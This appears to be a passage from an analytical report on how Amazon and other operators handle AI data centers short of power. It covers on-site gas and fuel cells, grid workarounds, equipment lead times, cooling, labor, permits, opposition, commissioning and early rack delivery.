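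The air permit took less than six months, from an application dated 4 August 2025 to approval on 21 January 2026. Satellite images from 24 July showed land clearing, and Amazon then filed construction permits for three data center buildings. The site therefore cannot power the racks that AWS expected in August. Amazon describes the gas plant as temporary in that it intends to move the campus to grid service when a connection becomes available.

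State politics could still slow projects like this one. Texas governor Greg Abbott announced a pause in data center approvals in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether the pause affects a site that already has its air permit.

Amazon has also confirmed talks with the developers of a 4.5 GW gas plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania, but has announced no agreement.

### Fuel cells in Ohio

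A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it. In a solid oxide fuel cell, the gas reacts with steam to form hydrogen. The hydrogen then combines with oxygen from the air across a ceramic layer, which drives a current through a circuit.

At Hilliard, near Columbus, AEP Ohio plans to install 228 Bloom Energy fuel cell units totaling 72.9 MW. They will take up 6.4 acres of Amazon's 142-acre campus, according to the Ohio Power Siting Board's *Staff Report of Investigation* (2025). The campus already had a load of 328 MW, and Amazon had asked for more. AEP Ohio told the city that it lacked the capacity to serve all the planned buildings, according to the City of Hilliard's *Data Center Fuel Cells FAQs*. The fuel cells would add about 22% to the existing supply, enough to power roughly 450 GB300 racks and their cooling.

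Bloom can deliver units quickly. In July 2025 it promised Oracle enough power for an entire data center within 90 days. Hilliard has taken much longer:

- **February 2025:** AEP Ohio asked the state's utilities commission to approve its agreement with Amazon.
- **June 2025:** The commission had approved it. AEP (2025) said the fuel cells would let data centers begin operating quickly.
- **September 2025:** The siting board approved the plant, 90 days after AEP Ohio applied.
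- **November 2025:** Hilliard appealed against the state's air permit, as the City of Hilliard's *Hilliard to appeal EPA fuel cell permit for Amazon site* records.
- **September 2026:** The city dropped the appeal, according to WOSU's *Hilliard drops appeal on permit for natural gas fuel cells* (2026).

AEP Ohio originally planned to start construction in January 2026 and finish around September 2027. The current schedule, in its *Scioto Darby Creek Road Fuel Cell System Project*, runs from early fall 2026 to early fall 2027. The start is now about nine months later but the finish date is nearly the same, which leaves little room for further delay. The appeal may have delayed the start, but AEP Ohio has not said so.

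The city had few other ways to object, because Ohio law gives the siting board sole authority over power plants of this size. The city's main concern was carbon dioxide, since the fuel cells could emit up to 1.45 million pounds a day. Two studies for the city found no health risk to neighbors at that rate. AEP Ohio says the fuel cells emit over 90% less nitrogen oxides than a similar turbine. These are the pollutants that most often complicate a gas plant's air permit, and lower emissions are a considerable advantage here because there are houses less than 1,000 feet from the campus.

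Gas supply may be a bigger risk to the schedule than the fuel cells. The cells need a new 8-inch pipeline, and the city's account doesn't include a final route for it.

AEP's agreement with Bloom for the fuel cells lasts six years, according to the City of Hilliard. But AEP expects to need seven to ten years to build enough transmission for full demand, according to WYSU's *AEP Ohio proposes onsite fuel-cell power generation for AWS, Cologix data centers* (2025). If the six years begin when the plant starts running, the agreement will end in 2033. Counted from early 2025, AEP's estimate means full grid service would begin between 2032 and 2035, so AEP and Bloom may have to extend the agreement. Even without an extension, the fuel cells will need new power modules after about five years.

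Amazon is paying all the costs at Hilliard but has not published the amount. The best available comparison is a 702 MW Bloom project in Wyoming, under contract to Google. AEP expects to spend about $4 billion on that project, according to *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW of Mainspring linear* (Howland, 2026). That is about $5.7 million per megawatt, before fuel.

### Flexible connections and batteries

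Under a flexible connection, the utility guarantees part of the load and may curtail the rest. This works if the local equipment can carry the full load and the shortage occurs only during a few hours of peak demand. It does not help a campus whose substation is unfinished, as at Litespeed, because the shortage there lasts all day.

A 100 MW site would give up about 2,200 MWh a year at the 0.25% annual rate that Norris and colleagues used in their estimate for US grids. That is equal to losing 60 MW for 36 hours. The developer could cover those hours with a backup supply. Most data centers have diesel generators, but air permits usually restrict the generators to emergencies and testing.

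Batteries suit this job well. A battery that can supply 60 MW for four hours stores 240 MWh and would cost about $60 million at recent US prices. It can cover an evening peak and recharge overnight. It cannot make up a constant shortage, because a site that is always short of power has none to spare for charging. A longer grid emergency would also empty it.

Google has a contract of this type with Indiana Michigan Power, an AEP utility, for its data center in Fort Wayne. The contract includes a custom arrangement for reducing demand, according to an April 2026 order by the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026). The case shows that a large data center operator will accept flexible terms, but it is not evidence that those terms got Google connected sooner, because the utility had energized the site in November 2024. Amazon has not announced a comparable contract for any of the sites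 in the October reports.

On-site generation can also reduce how much grid capacity a customer has to reserve. AEP Ohio lets a new data center subtract its own generation from its contracted capacity if it has equipment that cuts its load instantly when a generator fails. The 85% minimum charge then applies to fewer megawatts.

### A site beside an existing power plant

A campus next to a power plant can take electricity from it without using the utility's transmission lines, an arrangement the industry calls "behind the meter." This can save years because the plant and its high-voltage equipment already exist.

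Amazon tried this at Susquehanna, a 2.5 GW nuclear plant owned mostly by Talen Energy. In 2024 Talen sold AWS a neighboring campus planned for 960 MW, with a direct connection to the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. An existing arrangement let the campus take 300 MW, but in November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an amendment that would have allowed more. The utilities AEP and Exelon had objected that the campus would rely on the grid for backup without paying its share of the cost.

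Talen and Amazon replaced the arrangement in June 2025. Under the new $18 billion deal, Talen will supply up to 1,920 MW to Amazon's data centers in Pennsylvania for 17 years, according to POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. Amazon would pay about $63 per MWh if it took the full amount for all 17 years, and more if deliveries build up gradually. The plant will feed the regional grid, and PPL Electric Utilities will carry the power to Amazon, according to BIC Magazine.

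The new agreement is much larger, but it gives Amazon less help with connections. Under the original plan, the plant supplied the campus directly. Amazon now buys electricity from Talen but still needs grid connection capacity from PPL at each campus, so the nuclear plant's output cannot reach the servers if a substation is late.

The Susquehanna campus has received at least some power. In late 2025 Talen Energy (2025) told investors that the site "has been electrified", but did not say how many megawatts it was using. Talen planned to move the existing 300 MW to grid delivery during a refueling outage in spring 2026, once PPL had finished transmission work. The plant was restarting by the time of Talen Energy's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), so the switch has probably happened, though the restart alone does not confirm it. Most of the 1,920 MW is best regarded as a supply agreement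 for campuses Amazon has not finished.

Local opposition can stop such a site before federal regulators get involved. In February 2026, commissioners in Montour County, Pennsylvania, unanimously refused to rezone farmland near another Talen plant for a data center, according to Good (2026). Talen still planned to sign a 1 GW contract with a data center customer for delivery in 2028.

### Leased space

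AWS can also install racks in another company's building. In November 2025 it signed a 15-year lease with Cipher Mining, a bitcoin company that had sites with large grid connections. The lease covers 300 MW and is worth about $5.5 billion, or $1.2 million per megawatt a year. Cipher was due to deliver the liquid-cooled space in two phases between July and the end of 2026, with the first phase due about eight months after signing.

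Former bitcoin sites are attractive because they already have a grid connection, which is the scarce part, though the owner usually has to build new halls for AI racks. If the landlord finishes late, the tenant can be left waiting just as it would be for a late utility. CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast in November 2025 because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data center. Leases also outlast most shortages. If Amazon leased the Cipher space to cover an 18-month gap, it would still be paying for it more than 13 years after the gap closed, which makes sense only if it expects to need both sites.

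### Covering a 60 MW gap for 18 months

Suppose a site needs 100 MW and the grid can supply only 40 MW for the next 18 months. At 161 kW per GB300 rack, including cooling, the site can run about 250 racks at first, leaving another 370 without power. To run those, the developer could buy 60 MW of fuel cells or rent gas turbines.

At the Wyoming project's price, the fuel cells would cost $342 million. Construction at Hilliard should take about a year, so the fuel cells would start running in month 12 even if the developer already had every permit. Hilliard should take about 31 months from the first filing to power. On that timetable, the grid connection would be ready more than a year before the fuel cells.

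Turbine rental prices are mostly private, so the comparison below assumes $40,000 per megawatt a month. It also assumes 75 MW of turbines, including spares, and allows six months to get them running, slightly longer than the air permit took at GW Ranch. The two sets of emissions figures for Hilliard imply that the fuel cells use about 7.1 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh and a turbine uses about 9.5 million. Gas costs $4 per million Btu.

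| | Fuel cells, bought | Gas turbines, rented |
|---|---|---|
| First power | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| Use before full grid service | 6 months | 12 months |
| Equipment | $342 million | $36 million |
| Gas | $7 million | $20 million |
| Total | $349 million | $56 million |
| Cost per MWh | About $1,330 | About $107 |

Neither total includes maintenance or a gas pipeline. The turbines cost less and deliver twice as much electricity before the grid connection is ready. The rent would have to be about nine times higher for the totals to match, so the result depends little on the assumed price. At $107 per MWh, electricity from the turbines still costs more than grid power, for which the average American industrial customer pays about $85.

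Fuel cells cost much less per MWh when they are used for longer. If the site ran them at full output for six years, the purchase price would come to about $108 per MWh and the gas to another $28. That is still expensive, but they would cause far less local pollution, and the developer could keep using them if the grid connection was delayed again. Hilliard is closer to this case because it has homes nearby and faces a wait of seven years or more for full transmission service.

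## Building the halls, electrical systems and cooling

Once a campus has power, from the grid or its own turbines, the electricity still has to reach the racks and the heat has to leave the building. Contractors typically need 12 to 18 months to build a large data center. They finish on time only if the developer ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times well in advance, enough electricians come to the site, and the local government approves the plans.

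### From the substation to the rack

A large campus receives electricity at 100,000 volts or more, and a GPU runs on about one volt. The equipment in between lowers the voltage in stages, isolates faults and covers outages:

1. **Substation transformers** lower the supply to between about 13,000 and 35,000 volts, which suits the cables that run around the campus.
2. **Switchgear**, which consists of cabinets of large circuit breakers, divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off a faulty section before the damage spreads.
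3. **Smaller transformers** beside each hall lower the voltage again, to 415 or 480 volts.
4. **Backup supply** takes over when the grid fails. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start.
5. **Busways**, which are metal-cased conductors above the racks, carry power along each row.
6. **Power shelves** inside the rack convert it to direct current at about 50 volts, and converters beside the chips do the rest.

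A hall can use only as much power as the smallest stage of its electrical system can carry. With 30 MW of transformers but 20 MW of UPS, it can run 20 MW of protected servers. Operators also leave some capacity unused. A hall with five 5 MW power units may run only 20 MW of servers, so that any one unit can fail without shutting anything down.

Some of this equipment takes longer to get than the building takes to build. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, give these waits as of June:

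| Equipment | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|
| Bushings for transformer tap changers | 3 to 5 years |
| Main product lines of GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3 to 4 years |
| Most other critical equipment | More than 1 year |

A tap changer adjusts a large transformer's output voltage, and a bushing is an insulated conductor that carries current through a metal casing. The manufacturer cannot ship the transformer without them, so the lack of either can delay the substation.

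These waits apply to a buyer who orders now. The largest cloud companies reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, and buyers often pay in advance to hold a place. This favors Amazon over smaller developers, though Amazon has not published its own delivery dates. Expanding a factory takes two to three years, so added capacity will not shorten the waits soon. Hitachi Energy announced a new transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it before 2028. Meanwhile, some US companies buy from Chinese manufacturers, and others order prefabricated modules that arrive with much of the wiring done.

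Long waits also force developers to choose electrical equipment before they know which chips the hall will hold. A company that ordered switchgear in 2023 for a hall opening in 2026 ordered it before Nvidia had announced the GB300 or its predecessor.

### From the chip to the outside air

Suppose water has to remove 120 kW of heat from a 140 kW rack and may warm by 10°C on the way through. Water absorbs 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms, so the rack needs about 3 liters a second. Air warming by the same amount would have to flow at about 10 cubic meters a second, far too much to push through one cabinet.

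The coolant flows through cold plates fixed to the chips and then to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. In most designs, the heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second loop of water that runs through the building. Keeping the loops separate protects the narrow channels in the cold plates from dirt in the building's pipes.

The second loop releases its heat outdoors in one of three ways. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. A cooling tower evaporates water, which works better than a dry cooler in hot weather but uses a lot of water. A chiller is a refrigeration machine, and it uses electricity that could otherwise run servers.

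Warmer coolant makes dry coolers, the cheapest option, practical in more places. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes systems that accept coolant at 45°C and need no refrigeration where the outdoor air is reliably cool. Dry coolers have less margin in West Texas, where summer afternoons can approach 40°C. For its planned Pecos County campus there, Amazon intends to use water unfit for drinking or irrigation, and may also use produced water, the wastewater from oil and gas wells.

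AWS designed its own liquid cooling after rejecting the systems on sale. Amazon describes a closed loop that carries specially made fluid between cold plates and a heat rejection system, typically at "hot tub" temperatures. Because the fluid is reused, the loop doesn't add to the building's water use. AWS also designed the coolant distribution unit, which it says is more powerful and efficient than those on the market. Its engineers went from a whiteboard sketch to a prototype in four months and delivered the first production unit 11 months later.

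AWS built a cooling unit called the In-Row Heat Exchanger for Nvidia's GB200 racks, the generation before the GB300. It stands in the row beside the racks, pumps liquid through their cold plates and uses fans to transfer the heat to the air in the hall. The building's existing air system then removes the heat.

Dave Brown, an AWS vice president, said that commercial equipment would have taken too much floor space or greatly increased water use, according to Newsio (2025). New buildings designed around liquid cooling would have taken too long. AWS can install the heat exchanger in new and existing halls, and TechRadar reports that it needs no changes to existing infrastructure.

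That can be true of the pipes and walls, but the air system still has to be large enough for the extra heat. A hall built to remove 20 MW of heat can remove that much whichever racks produce it. AWS can therefore convert an older hall to liquid cooling fairly quickly, which makes cooling a less likely reason than power for racks to remain in a warehouse. Cooling can't be ruled out at individual sites, because AWS has not said how many halls have the equipment.

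### How a hall can have room but no power

A hall planned for 1,000 racks at 20 kW each has 20 MW for its servers. That is enough for ordinary equipment, since a typical rack draws 7 to 20 kW, according to TechSpot. If the operator instead installs GB300 racks at 140 kW each, the hall can power only 142 of them, and the other 858 positions stay empty.

The same thing happens in a hall that already has tenants. If 700 of the positions hold 20 kW racks, they use 14 MW. The remaining 6 MW can run 42 GB300 racks, which leaves 258 positions without power.

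A refit can change how the hall distributes its 20 MW. Contractors can add liquid cooling, strengthen the floor and install heavier busways so that one position receives 140 kW. The operator can also remove old racks, but it has to remove seven to run one GB300 rack, and those seven may be earning money.

The next table shows how many GB300 racks the hall could run after various changes. It assumes that before these changes, cooling and other building loads add 20% to the servers' power, so the hall draws 24 MW in total.

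| Change to the hall | GB300 racks it can run |
|---|---|
| Heavier busways and liquid cooling only | 142 |
| Racks also capped at 120 kW, so they run more slowly | 166 |
| No cap, but building loads cut from 20% to 10% | 155 |
| Server supply raised from 20 MW to 140 MW | 1,000 |

More efficient cooling frees about 1.8 MW, but the operator can use it only if the hall's transformers and UPS can carry the extra load. Filling every position would take seven times the original supply, so the operator would need new transformers, backup power, outdoor cooling and a larger allocation from the utility. For a smaller increase, new cables may be enough if another building on the campus has spare power.

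How long racks wait to be installed at AWS sites that lack power depends on the cause of the shortage. If equipment such as a substation or switchgear is late, the empty rack positions can fill within weeks once it starts up. An older hall planned for 20 kW racks can't power a full set of the denser GB300 racks, so most of its positions will stay empty for as long as it holds GB300s, and Amazon has to find another building.

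### Electricians, plumbers and housing

AI halls require more work from skilled trades than ordinary ones. Electricians install heavier cables and more switchgear, and plumbers and pipefitters install the cooling loops, which conventional air-cooled halls don't have.

According to 龙, Kalyanaraman told the September staff meeting that Amazon is paying to build housing for these workers in West Texas because electricians and plumbers are scarce. They will live there for two or three years, until the project is finished. The account doesn't name the site. Amazon's largest known project in the area is GW Ranch, in Pecos County. The county has only about 15,000 residents, and a campus the size of GW Ranch can need thousands of construction workers at once.

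Other developers in rural Texas also house their workers in camps. The Star's *AI 'man camps' offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas* (2026) describes camps with game rooms and shuttle rides to work, in places with too few houses or motel rooms for a temporary workforce. The steaks and golf simulators suggest that developers are competing for the same electricians and can no longer attract them with housing alone.

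Electricians were leaving Abilene, Texas, for sites that paid at least three times as much, according to a CNBC report relayed by Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Data centers in Texas pay electricians 75% more than home builders do, so new homes there take two months longer to finish, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exploding number of AI data center build-outs delay Texas housing projects*.

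The trade association Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that US construction needed to hire 349,000 workers in 2026. News articles often cite this figure as a national shortage, but as Voltgrid News points out, it covers all construction, including houses, roads and factories. It does not measure how many data centers are short of electricians.

Higher wages can solve a labor shortage at one project, but they mostly draw workers from another site, which may also be Amazon's. Training increases the number of workers, but slowly. Amazon plans to train up to 100,000 workers a year by the end of 2028 for itself and its construction partners, according to *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *AI companies are recruiting electricians and carpenters by the thousands* (Quartz, 2026) reports that Meta, Google and the investment firm BlackRock also pay for apprenticeships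 and short courses. A US electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so these programs will do little for halls under construction now.

Prefabrication helps sooner because it moves much of the wiring and pipework to a factory. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the companies now paying high wages and building housing in Abilene are increasingly choosing prefabrication for their next sites.

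### Permits and local opposition

A data center usually needs zoning approval, building permits and an air permit for its generators. A campus with its own power plant may also need a gas pipeline, which involves more agencies and landowners.

Oracle and the developer, STACK Infrastructure, wanted to run Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, on gas turbines in two separate plants. They requested a limit for each plant of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter permit. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They later ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments.

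Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. But the fuel cells needed the same new pipeline, and the state had already refused to let it cross state land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029. The project had money and a customer, but the delay grew to years because each change of plan needed another approval.

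Two research groups have tried to measure how much construction local opposition has stopped:

| Period in 2026 | Counted by | Projects | Planned investment | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September | Relae, in McLaren | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

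The first-quarter figures are from *Q1 2026*, a report by Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's second-quarter count. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's count of 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae left out projects that were only delayed, so the table is not evidence that opposition fell.

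The $68 billion figure is Data Center Watch's count. It covers every company's projects, including some that may still go ahead, so it is a poor measure of how much Amazon has lost. Bloomberg reported the figure 11 days before AWS chief executive Matt Garman published a post about the opposition. It is often described as Amazon's, and Uko (2026) attaches it to the company in the headline *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*.

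Garman (2026) warns in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* that more than 100 moratoriums, or temporary bans on new data centers, are under consideration across the country. New York became the first state to adopt one on 14 July, halting large data centers for up to a year, and lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay them, according to Good.

Amazon has faced opposition at several of its sites. It withdrew a plan for 7.2 million square feet of data centers in Louisa County, Virginia, after residents objected to its effect on water and the rural landscape, according to TechTarget's *AWS tables Virginia data center after community pushback*. Officials in Loudoun County, the hub of northern Virginia's data center industry, object to an 800,000-square-foot Amazon project on a former university campus.

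Commissioners in Andrews County, Texas, voted unanimously in May 2026 to oppose large data centers, battery storage and power plants, according to *Amazon's Permian Playbook* (Trinetti, 2026), an article about the West Texas sites Amazon leases. Texas counties have little power to block such projects, so the commissioners asked the state legislature to regulate them.

Residents most often complain about rising power bills, groundwater, noise and air pollution, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns* (2026). Many also doubt that their town will get much in return. Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026) explains that a data center can employ thousands of people during construction but fewer than a tenth as many afterwards. In a recent AP-NORC poll, about six in ten Americans favored limits on new data centers.

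Garman disputes the complaints about water and power bills. He writes that the average Amazon data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 42 households, compared with 170,000 gallons at a typical data center. On power bills, he blames an old grid and notes that electricity costs have fallen in Indiana and Mississippi, two states with many data centers.

The water figure is good evidence against claims that every data center drains the local supply, but it is an average across Amazon's sites. A town deciding on one large campus needs to know how much water that campus will use in the hottest week of the year. The comparison between states is weaker evidence because fuel prices, weather and regulation also affect bills. Amazon's dispute with PacifiCorp over who should pay for new lines shows why households might worry about the cost.

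On 2 October, Garman announced Built Together, a program that will spend more than $1 billion over five years in communities near Amazon's data centers. It will pay students' remaining community college costs for certain courses, train construction workers and make more than 30,000 homes and 300 schools and community buildings more energy efficient. Local officials and community groups will help choose other projects, such as roads, parks and fire equipment. Amazon has also stopped asking government agencies to sign nondisclosure agreements about its projects, according to *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

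The program costs about $200 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $220 billion Amazon plans to invest in 2026. Amazon had already spent more than $1 billion in these communities over the previous three years. The new grants may help where residents mainly want a share of the benefits, but they will not make a campus quieter, and ending the secrecy may do more to build trust.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition rarely stops a project that already has land, power and equipment orders. Most canceled projects were at an early stage, and the Indiana counties that had adopted moratoriums had no data centers. They published this a month before New York acted, so the part about moratoriums is now out of date. Their main point still holds for the racks Amazon received in 2026, since the halls for those racks needed local approval long ago. A campus rejected this year would probably have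 opened in 2028 or later.

### Were half of US data centers late?

In April 2026, several outlets reported that about half of the US data centers planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. 龙 repeated the claim in October as background to Amazon's unpowered racks. The claim comes from a study by the market intelligence firm Sightline Climate that covered data centers worldwide and predicted only delays.

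In that study, published on 24 February, Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 would not open by the end of the year. The method had four steps:

1. Sightline built a database of 777 projects above 50 MW announced since 2024, with a total of 190 GW.
2. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, had announced that they would open in 2026.
3. Only about 5 GW of this was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress.
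4. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity had slipped, and another 10% of projects had moved their dates with little notice.

The estimate of 30% to 50% is a judgment based on the last two steps. If the database were complete and building took at least 12 months, nearly all of the 11 GW (69% of the total) would miss the deadline. Wang chose a range closer to the 2025 record, perhaps because some projects had made progress that the database did not show.

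Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) and Latitude Media (2026) correctly reported the finding as global and about delays. On 1 April, Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States, where about 12 GW was due in 2026. The claim then spread in a stronger form, and Futurism (2026) wrote of "delays or outright cancellations". 龙 applies the global figure of 16 GW to the claim about US data centers.

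Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the US claim. They say Sightline's database consists mostly of large, publicly announced projects, many from inexperienced developers who never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased sites.

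SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast and keeps most of its satellite evidence private, and a forecast that hasn't changed isn't necessarily right. But Amazon's figures suggest that Sightline missed a lot of construction. Latitude Media reports that the 16 GW planned for 2026 was nearly triple what was built in 2025, which implies that the world added 5 to 6 GW that year. AWS alone reported adding 3.9 GW of power. Even if Amazon counted some capacity that its halls could not yet use, it is unlikely to have built around two-thirds of the world's new data centers.

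The study is therefore reasonable evidence that announced opening dates are unreliable, especially for new developers, but poor evidence about AWS, which has built data centers for about 20 years and doesn't announce most of its opening dates.

### Tests before the racks arrive

A finished hall has to pass a series of tests, called commissioning, before the operator puts expensive racks in it. The details vary, but most large projects follow five stages:

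1. **Factory tests.** The manufacturer runs each transformer, generator and cooling unit before shipping it, often with the buyer's engineers watching.
2. **Inspection on site.** Engineers check for shipping damage and confirm that contractors installed and wired the equipment correctly.
3. **Startup.** Technicians switch on each machine separately and check its settings.
4. **System tests.** They run each complete system, such as the backup power or a cooling loop, and make parts of it fail.
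5. **Integrated test.** They run everything together at full load and cut the power.

Large electric heaters called load banks take the place of the servers in the last two stages. In the integrated test, the UPS must carry the full load without a break until the generators take over, and the cooling must keep running throughout. The engineers then switch the hall back to grid power and repeat the test with one generator, pump or UPS unit out of service.

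Liquid cooling also requires contractors to pressure-test the pipes for leaks and flush them until the filters come out clean, because a metal shaving can block a cold plate. Ordinary load banks heat only the air, so engineers need additional heaters that connect to the liquid loop.

A pump failure is much more urgent in a liquid-cooled hall than in an air-cooled one. If the loop holds 200 liters for each rack and the rack puts 120 kW into it, the liquid warms by 10°C in about 70 seconds once the loop stops releasing heat outside. The pumps therefore need backup power that starts immediately, and the test has to confirm that it does.

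Full-load testing of a 20 MW hall also requires 20 MW for the load banks, plus whatever the cooling uses. Generators can supply some of the tests, but engineers cannot check the switch from grid to backup power until the grid connection works. A late substation therefore delays commissioning as well as the racks, and the hall may still need several weeks of tests after grid power arrives. AWS can shorten the wait by testing the first part of a hall while contractors finish the rest.

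### Signs that a project is slipping

Contractors can put up a data center's outer shell quickly, so a finished shell doesn't mean the data center is nearly ready. The electrical and cooling work takes longer, and missing equipment is often the first visible sign of a delay.

In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius within about four months, a very ambitious schedule that relied on prefabricated parts. By September, late deliveries had stretched the schedule to six months, and an executive said the building was nearly ready. Satellite images that month showed only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof. The rest were still not in place on 15 December, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished the 50 MW in January or February 2026. That was fast by industry standards, but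 a customer who had timed its racks to the original promise would have had half of them sitting unused for about six months.

Satellite images from 29 October 2025 showed that several buildings also lacked chillers at a campus in Denton, Texas, that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave. Core Scientific had planned to start delivering capacity by mid-2025, but then reported permitting problems, a redesign for Nvidia's new racks and bad weather. CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast in November 2025.

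Public records can give an earlier warning of delays. A developer that changes its air permit application or pipeline route will probably miss its original date, as Oracle's project did. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as speculative until it has at least two of three things: secured land, a definite power supply and approved permits. They also check whether the developer has ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive, since a company that has not ordered its transformers a year before the planned opening is very unlikely to open on time.

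Outsiders can see chillers, generators and substations from above, but they depend on the operator for information about the switchgear and pipes inside a hall. Amazon publishes no schedule for individual buildings. Its managers should learn of a delay much sooner than outsiders, from late deliveries, unfilled electrical jobs and failed tests. They may still learn of it only after the racks for that hall have left the factory.

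## Taking delivery early, storing racks and installing them

The factory ships racks on dates that Amazon agreed to months earlier, and the hall meant for them may not be ready by then. Early Rack Receipt changes who owns the racks until it is.

### Who owns and pays for racks that are waiting

A company that buys a rack can take ownership, assume the risk of damage, pay and give final acceptance on different dates. US commercial law largely lets the buyer and seller choose those dates in their contract. Amazon's contracts with its rack suppliers are private, so the evidence of what changed comes from the outlets' accounts.

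Those accounts differ about the earlier practice. AWS used to take ownership only once a finished rack had reached a data center, according to TechSpot. 龙 writes that Amazon paid only after it had installed the equipment, and that suppliers bore the financing cost until then. Both may be right, because a buyer can own a rack on delivery and pay for it once it is running. Under the new process, Amazon takes the racks earlier in the supply chain and so has to pay earlier, according to SecurityDog.

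Suppose a manufacturer finishes $3 billion worth of racks on 1 September. Their hall gets power on 1 January, and installation takes a month. If the supplier used to keep racks until the hall could take them, the dates would be:

| Practice | Amazon owns the racks from | Amazon pays from |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, according to TechSpot | 1 January | Not stated |
| Earlier, according to 龙 | Not stated | 1 February |
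| Early Rack Receipt | Early September | Early September, or after any credit period |

The outlets' dates are only a month apart, and by either account the suppliers had $3 billion tied up for at least four months while the hall waited for power. Amazon now has that money tied up instead. If its suppliers allow 60 days' credit, Amazon pays in November, but no outlet has reported the credit terms.

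The change helps suppliers. Contract manufacturers assemble most AI racks from parts they must buy first, and they often earn only a few percent on each rack. A manufacturer that borrows at 6% a year pays 2.5% of a rack's value in interest over five months, which could take much of its profit. Suppliers have good reason to favor a customer that pays early, though there is no report in any of the accounts that they asked Amazon to.

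As the owner, Amazon would normally also bear the loss if a rack's value fell because Nvidia released a faster one, and probably if someone stole it from the warehouse. Responsibility for faults is less clear. Few warehouses can supply a rack with 140 kW and liquid cooling, so most staged racks can't be tested at full load until they reach a data hall. If the warranty starts at delivery, a rack that waits eight months uses up eight months of it before that test. A buyer of Amazon's size would normally negotiate a later start, but Amazon has not published its terms.

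Oracle can pass some of these costs to customers. In *From the Q3 earnings call*, it reports signing more than $29 billion of contracts under which customers bring their own hardware or pay in advance. If a data hall is late, the customer, rather than Oracle, may have money tied up in idle racks.

### Why Amazon accepts racks it cannot install yet

In these accounts, Amazon takes delivery early mainly because buyers compete for supply. If Amazon declines finished racks because a hall is late, the supplier can sell them, or the parts for the next ones, to another company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried not to allocate chips to customers whose data centers were not ready. A buyer with its own warehouse can accept the racks anyway, which gives the supplier less reason to give that buyer's place to another customer.

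In late 2025, however, Amazon told investors, "We are not constrained in any way in buying Nvidia," as quoted in Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* Days later, the AI company OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from AWS, which Stratechery took as further evidence that Amazon could get plenty of chips. The remark came about ten months before the August emails, and AWS's planned purchases grew greatly in between. A company may also have little trouble buying chips because it takes them whenever they are ready. Still, the remark is a reason to be careful with the claim that Amazon would have lost these particular racks, and nobody has published evidence for that claim.

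龙 argues that rivals who got the racks first would probably leave them idle too. This is speculation, and some rivals surely have powered space. Even if 龙 were right, Amazon would still have a reason to buy early, because a competitor whose substation opened first could rent out its racks while Amazon waited for delivery.

The second reason is that Amazon has to order racks before it knows which halls will be ready. Making the chips and memory and assembling them into a rack takes many months. AWS's "Titus" design aims to go from breaking ground to running servers in under 35 weeks, according to Briefs' *Amazon Is Building Its Next-Gen AI Data Centers In Under 35 Weeks* (2026). Even with construction that fast, racks that take eight months to arrive have to be ordered around the time construction starts, before Amazon can foresee a late transformer or a bad test result.

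A Titus site has about 68 MW of computing capacity, up from about 58 MW in the earlier design. The 68 MW can power about 485 GB300 racks at 140 kW each. AWS expected $3 billion worth of racks each month, which would fill one and a half to two such sites. Amazon therefore needs a steady supply of finished halls, and a delay at one of them leaves hundreds of racks with nowhere to be installed.

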